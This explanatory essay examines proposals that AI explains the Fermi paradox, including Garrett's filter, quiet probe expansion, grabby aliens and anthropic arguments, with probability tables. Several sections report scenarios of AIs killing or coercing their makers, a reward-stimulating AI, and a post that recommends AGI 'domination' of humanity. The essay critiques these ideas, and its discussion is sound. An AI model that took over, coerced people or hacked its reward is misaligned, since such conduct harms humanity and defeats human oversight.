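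The objection holds even if the AI is friendly, because an AI that looked after its makers could also seek more energy and raw materials. If anything, AI makes the lack of any sign of aliens more puzzling, because machines don't need air or food and can make longer journeys.

Garrett accepts that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy, but he takes the absence of any such civilisation as further support for a filter that stops civilisations within a few centuries. That absence shows only that something stops them, and whatever does so would also have to stop an AI that survives its makers. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) makes the same criticism, and one of its readers found it illogical that Garrett's AI would help with space exploration yet never explore for itself.

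De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, tried to estimate how the two effects balance. He treated the creation of an AI that can communicate between stars as an extra hurdle, which makes AIs rarer than their makers. But he let AIs last longer, with a median of a million years against a thousand for biological civilisations. When he drew all the factors of the Drake equation at random from wide ranges, the two effects roughly cancelled:

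| Which intelligence dominates the Galaxy | Main case | If life may be far harder to start |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 48% | 3.5% |
| Biological | 16% | 1.5% |
| Neither | 36% | about 95% |

De Visscher assumed that AIs spread faster, so he counted any galaxy with detectable AI as dominated by AI. This slightly favors AI, but his main conclusion, that a detectable intelligence would probably be artificial, holds in both columns. Whether there is anything to detect depends almost entirely on how easily life begins.

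### AIs that die or stay at home

AI could still be the filter if the AIs die too. Garrett's nuclear war would kill them, since it would destroy the data centres along with the cities. But the AIs would have to die nearly every time. If only one in a million of those 10 million civilisations left behind an AI that could spread, there would have been about ten such AIs.

The AIs may also survive but not want to expand into space. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, an earlier version of Lewis's essay on LessWrong, described an AI that only wants to stimulate its own reward signal, which it could do without leaving its solar system. The astrophysicist Sergei Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations will hand their big decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire if the main motives for one are prestige and romance.

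Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes a gloomier version in which the filter is a falling birth rate. In his model, the world's fertility settles at about 1.35 children per woman, and fewer than 10,000 people are left by roughly the year 3000. Machines could carry on without them, but Dougan argues that we don't see machines colonising the Galaxy because they never become conscious, remain tools, and stop working once their users are extinct. This overstates the need for consciousness. Bacteria have spread over the whole Earth, presumably without being conscious, and a probe programmed to copy itself wouldn't need to be conscious either.

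All of these AIs have to behave alike, although unrelated civilisations built them. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a 2026 LessWrong post, tries to explain how that could happen. It argues that either humanity is first, or something prevents every civilisation like ours from leaving a large footprint in space. According to the post, large-scale space industry needs enormous amounts of computation, and anybody who has that much will build AGI first because it brings benefits sooner. Biological people would never all agree to keep their footprint small for millions of years, but an AGI could keep it small by killing, persuading or coercing them. The post treats coercion as the most likely of the three.

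The paper concludes that AGI that leaves people in charge is probably not a stable outcome on Earth, and that safety researchers should perhaps aim for a humane form of domination instead.

A commenter objected that we don't see any large AI civilisations either, so whether AIs dominate their makers is a separate question. The commenter added that our searches may not be good enough, and that AIs might destroy themselves or hide for fear of others. The author replied that if AIs dominate their makers, we only need to explain the AIs' restraint to account for seeing no civilisations, but if they don't, we must explain the makers' restraint as well.

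That reply is partly fair, but the second explanation is the harder one. An AGI that dominated its own civilisation could keep it small, but couldn't make the AGI of another civilisation, thousands of light years away, share that goal. The post also dismisses too quickly the possibility that we are first, since Sandberg and colleagues estimate a better than even chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

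### Quiet expansion

Perhaps AIs do expand, but in a way we wouldn't notice. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) starts from a threshold it calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. A civilisation crosses this threshold when AI can design, run, repair and extend its industry away from the home planet, with little help from living beings, and can launch probes to other stars. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from crossing it.

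Past the threshold, Ivliev argues, sending probes becomes very cheap. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times10\times(3\times10^{6})^2=4.5\times10^{13}\ \text{joules}$$

which is about what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. At that speed, the probe would cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years. It could carry archives, genomes and the means to build more probes, as insurance against a disaster at home. Ivliev writes the condition for sending such backups as pV > c. Here V is the value a civilisation places on its survival and knowledge, p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would end it if it stayed in one place, and c is the cost of the backups. The formula leaves out the chance that a backup works, but with a cost this low the conclusion probably survives.

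He accepts Popov's point about empires but thinks a rational AI would still want backups. It would send small probes that stay dormant most of the time, limit their copying to avoid overrunning the Galaxy, and leave planets with life alone. There would be no galaxy-wide civilisation, and so no waste heat from one to detect.

Ivliev then asks why we haven't found any probes here, and gives four possibilities:

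1. No old civilisation that crossed the threshold arose close enough to reach us.
2. Such civilisations spread much more thinly than he expects.
3. Their probes are here, but too hard to detect.
4. Some universal social or ethical rule prevents even quiet probes.

Ivliev prefers the first explanation because it doesn't require many independent civilisations to maintain perfect secrecy or restraint. Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* emphasises the quietness, but in Ivliev's paper quietness explains only the lack of giant engineering projects. His explanation for the Fermi paradox is that no nearby civilisation got that far.

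The third possibility is more plausible than Ivliev suggests. A dormant 10-kilogram object on an asteroid would be extremely hard to find, and he says that searches for alien artefacts are underdeveloped. Finding nothing therefore barely changes the odds, as with a well-hidden AGI on Earth. The quieter he assumes the expansion to be, the less our failure to notice it supports his preferred answer.

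Ivliev's threshold suggests a better version of Garrett's proposal. An AI that killed its makers before it could run power stations and chip factories would soon stop working too, and nothing would be left to expand. The filter would be the period when AI can kill its makers but can't yet survive without them. A superintelligence could avoid this by waiting until it no longer needed anybody, but an accidental war could still happen during that period. The proposal still requires almost every civilisation to be destroyed in this way.

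### Grabby aliens

Fast expansion could also explain why we see nothing. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which spread in every direction at a constant speed, visibly change the space they control, and stop only when they meet one another. No civilisation like ours can arise in space they hold. The expanders in the model could be biological or AIs.

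It has three unknowns, and the authors estimate each from something we can observe:

- The chance that a grabby civilisation has started in a given region grows as a power of time, as in the "hard steps" argument about evolution. Earth's history suggests a power of about 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.
- The overall rate at which they start comes from treating today as a typical date for one to start, since our descendants might become grabby.
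- Their speed comes from the fact that we don't see them.

The model is meant to explain why we are here so early. With six hard steps, most civilisations should appear late, on planets of small stars that will far outlast the Sun. If such planets can stay habitable for over a trillion years, we are among the first 1% of civilisations to appear. Even if the limit is 10 billion years, we are among roughly the first 11%. Grabby civilisations would explain this because once they fill the universe, no new civilisation can appear in an empty part of it. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

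It seems impossible to miss something that fills nearly half the universe, but we could easily miss it if it travels almost as fast as its own light. Take any moment in the past. The places from which light has had time to reach us since then form a sphere around us. The places from which settlers have had time to reach us form a smaller sphere, whose radius is smaller by the ratio of their speed s to the speed of light c. If expanders start at random places, the share of visible ones that should already be here is therefore (s/c)<sup>3</sup>:

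| Speed of expansion | Already here | Visible but still on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 73% | 27% |
| 99% | 97% | 3% |

If any of the expanders in the middle column had existed, we wouldn't be here to look for them. An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against there being many slow expanders, but weak evidence against fast ones. Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below about a third of light speed fit the empty sky badly, and conclude that grabby civilisations travel at more than half the speed of light.

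Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* had debated the same idea years earlier. One calculated that an AI expanding at 99.9% of light speed from the far side of the Galaxy would give us only a hundred years' warning. Another replied that in such a crowded universe, nearly all observers who see an empty sky should live much earlier than we do, before the expanders had taken all the room. Under the 2021 model, this reasoning holds, but we are early compared with all the civilisations that the stars could eventually support. That comparison assumes that small stars can sometimes support life and that we can treat ourselves as a typical civilisation. The second assumption is as contestable here as in the debate about the anthropic shadow.

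The model counts strongly against Garrett's proposal. Hanson and colleagues calculate how many quiet civilisations there must be for each grabby one before we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to be active in our Galaxy now. Their middle estimates give a ratio of over 10 million if quiet civilisations last a million years. The required ratio rises as the lifetime falls, so at Garrett's 100 to 200 years it is at least 50 billion. If his one or two neighbours exist, the model implies that almost no successors to such civilisations, living or machine, ever expand.

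### Deadly AGI in our past light cone

Cogliati gave the commenter a fourth answer. If AGI is almost always deadly, nobody observes it for long on any quantum branch where it develops anywhere in our past light cone (all the events from which light could have reached us by now). In Cogliati's view, we see no alien AGI because we are not alive on the branches that have one.

The table shows that his reply depends on how fast deadly AGIs expand. At 99% of the speed of light, he is nearly right, since 97% of those we could see would already have killed us. At half the speed of light, seven out of eight would still be on the way, and we would be alive to see them. At that speed, one that started a billion light years away would be visible for a billion years before it arrived. His reply is exactly right only for something that moves at the speed of light. Hanson and colleagues mention one candidate,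 a civilisation that sets off vacuum decay.

If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, the fact that nothing has reached us in billions of years is evidence that fast, deadly AGIs are rare.

### What the empty sky says about AGI on Earth

Some people use the absence of visible alien civilisations to predict what AGI would do on Earth. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that unless we are unique, something must limit civilisations before their growth becomes visible across space. It concludes that an AI that consumes resources endlessly is not much of a worry, and that whatever limits civilisations is a greater one.

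The words "unless we are unique" carry most of the argument. Say that M other civilisations built AGI long enough ago for us to have noticed any expansion, and that each had an independent chance q of expanding visibly. The chance of an empty sky is (1 − q)<sup>M</sup>. If we reject any q that makes an empty sky less than 5% likely, we get these limits:

| Other civilisations that built AGI (M) | Highest chance of visible expansion (q) |
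|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 10 million | 1 in 3 million |

With no other civilisations, the sky is empty whatever AGI does. With Garrett's 10 million, AGI almost never leads to visible expansion. (The limits are looser for very fast expanders, if we count only those that we could have lived to see.)

Nobody knows how many other civilisations have built AGI, so we have to consider both the possibility that some have and the possibility that none has. Suppose you give equal chances to two theories, that AGI leads to visible expansion half the time and that it does so once in a thousand times. Suppose you also think there is a 50% chance that 100 other civilisations have built AGI and a 50% chance that none has. Seeing no expansion should then lower your belief in the first theory from 50% to 34%. If you were already 90% sure that no others had built AGI,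 your belief should fall only to 48%.

Lewis argues that the more confident you are that most of the filter lies ahead of us, the less you should expect an AI that takes over and expands, because many civilisations would have met that fate and we would see the results. Confidence that AI will do this is therefore a reason to think that civilisations like ours are rare. He points out that the sky would look the same as it does now if a planet had one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of producing intelligent life, and that life had only one chance in ten of surviving its own AI.

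Even if civilisations are common, the limit applies only to AGI that expands visibly. An AGI that killed everyone on Earth and then shut down, or spent the next billion years on one small planet, would be invisible to astronomers elsewhere.
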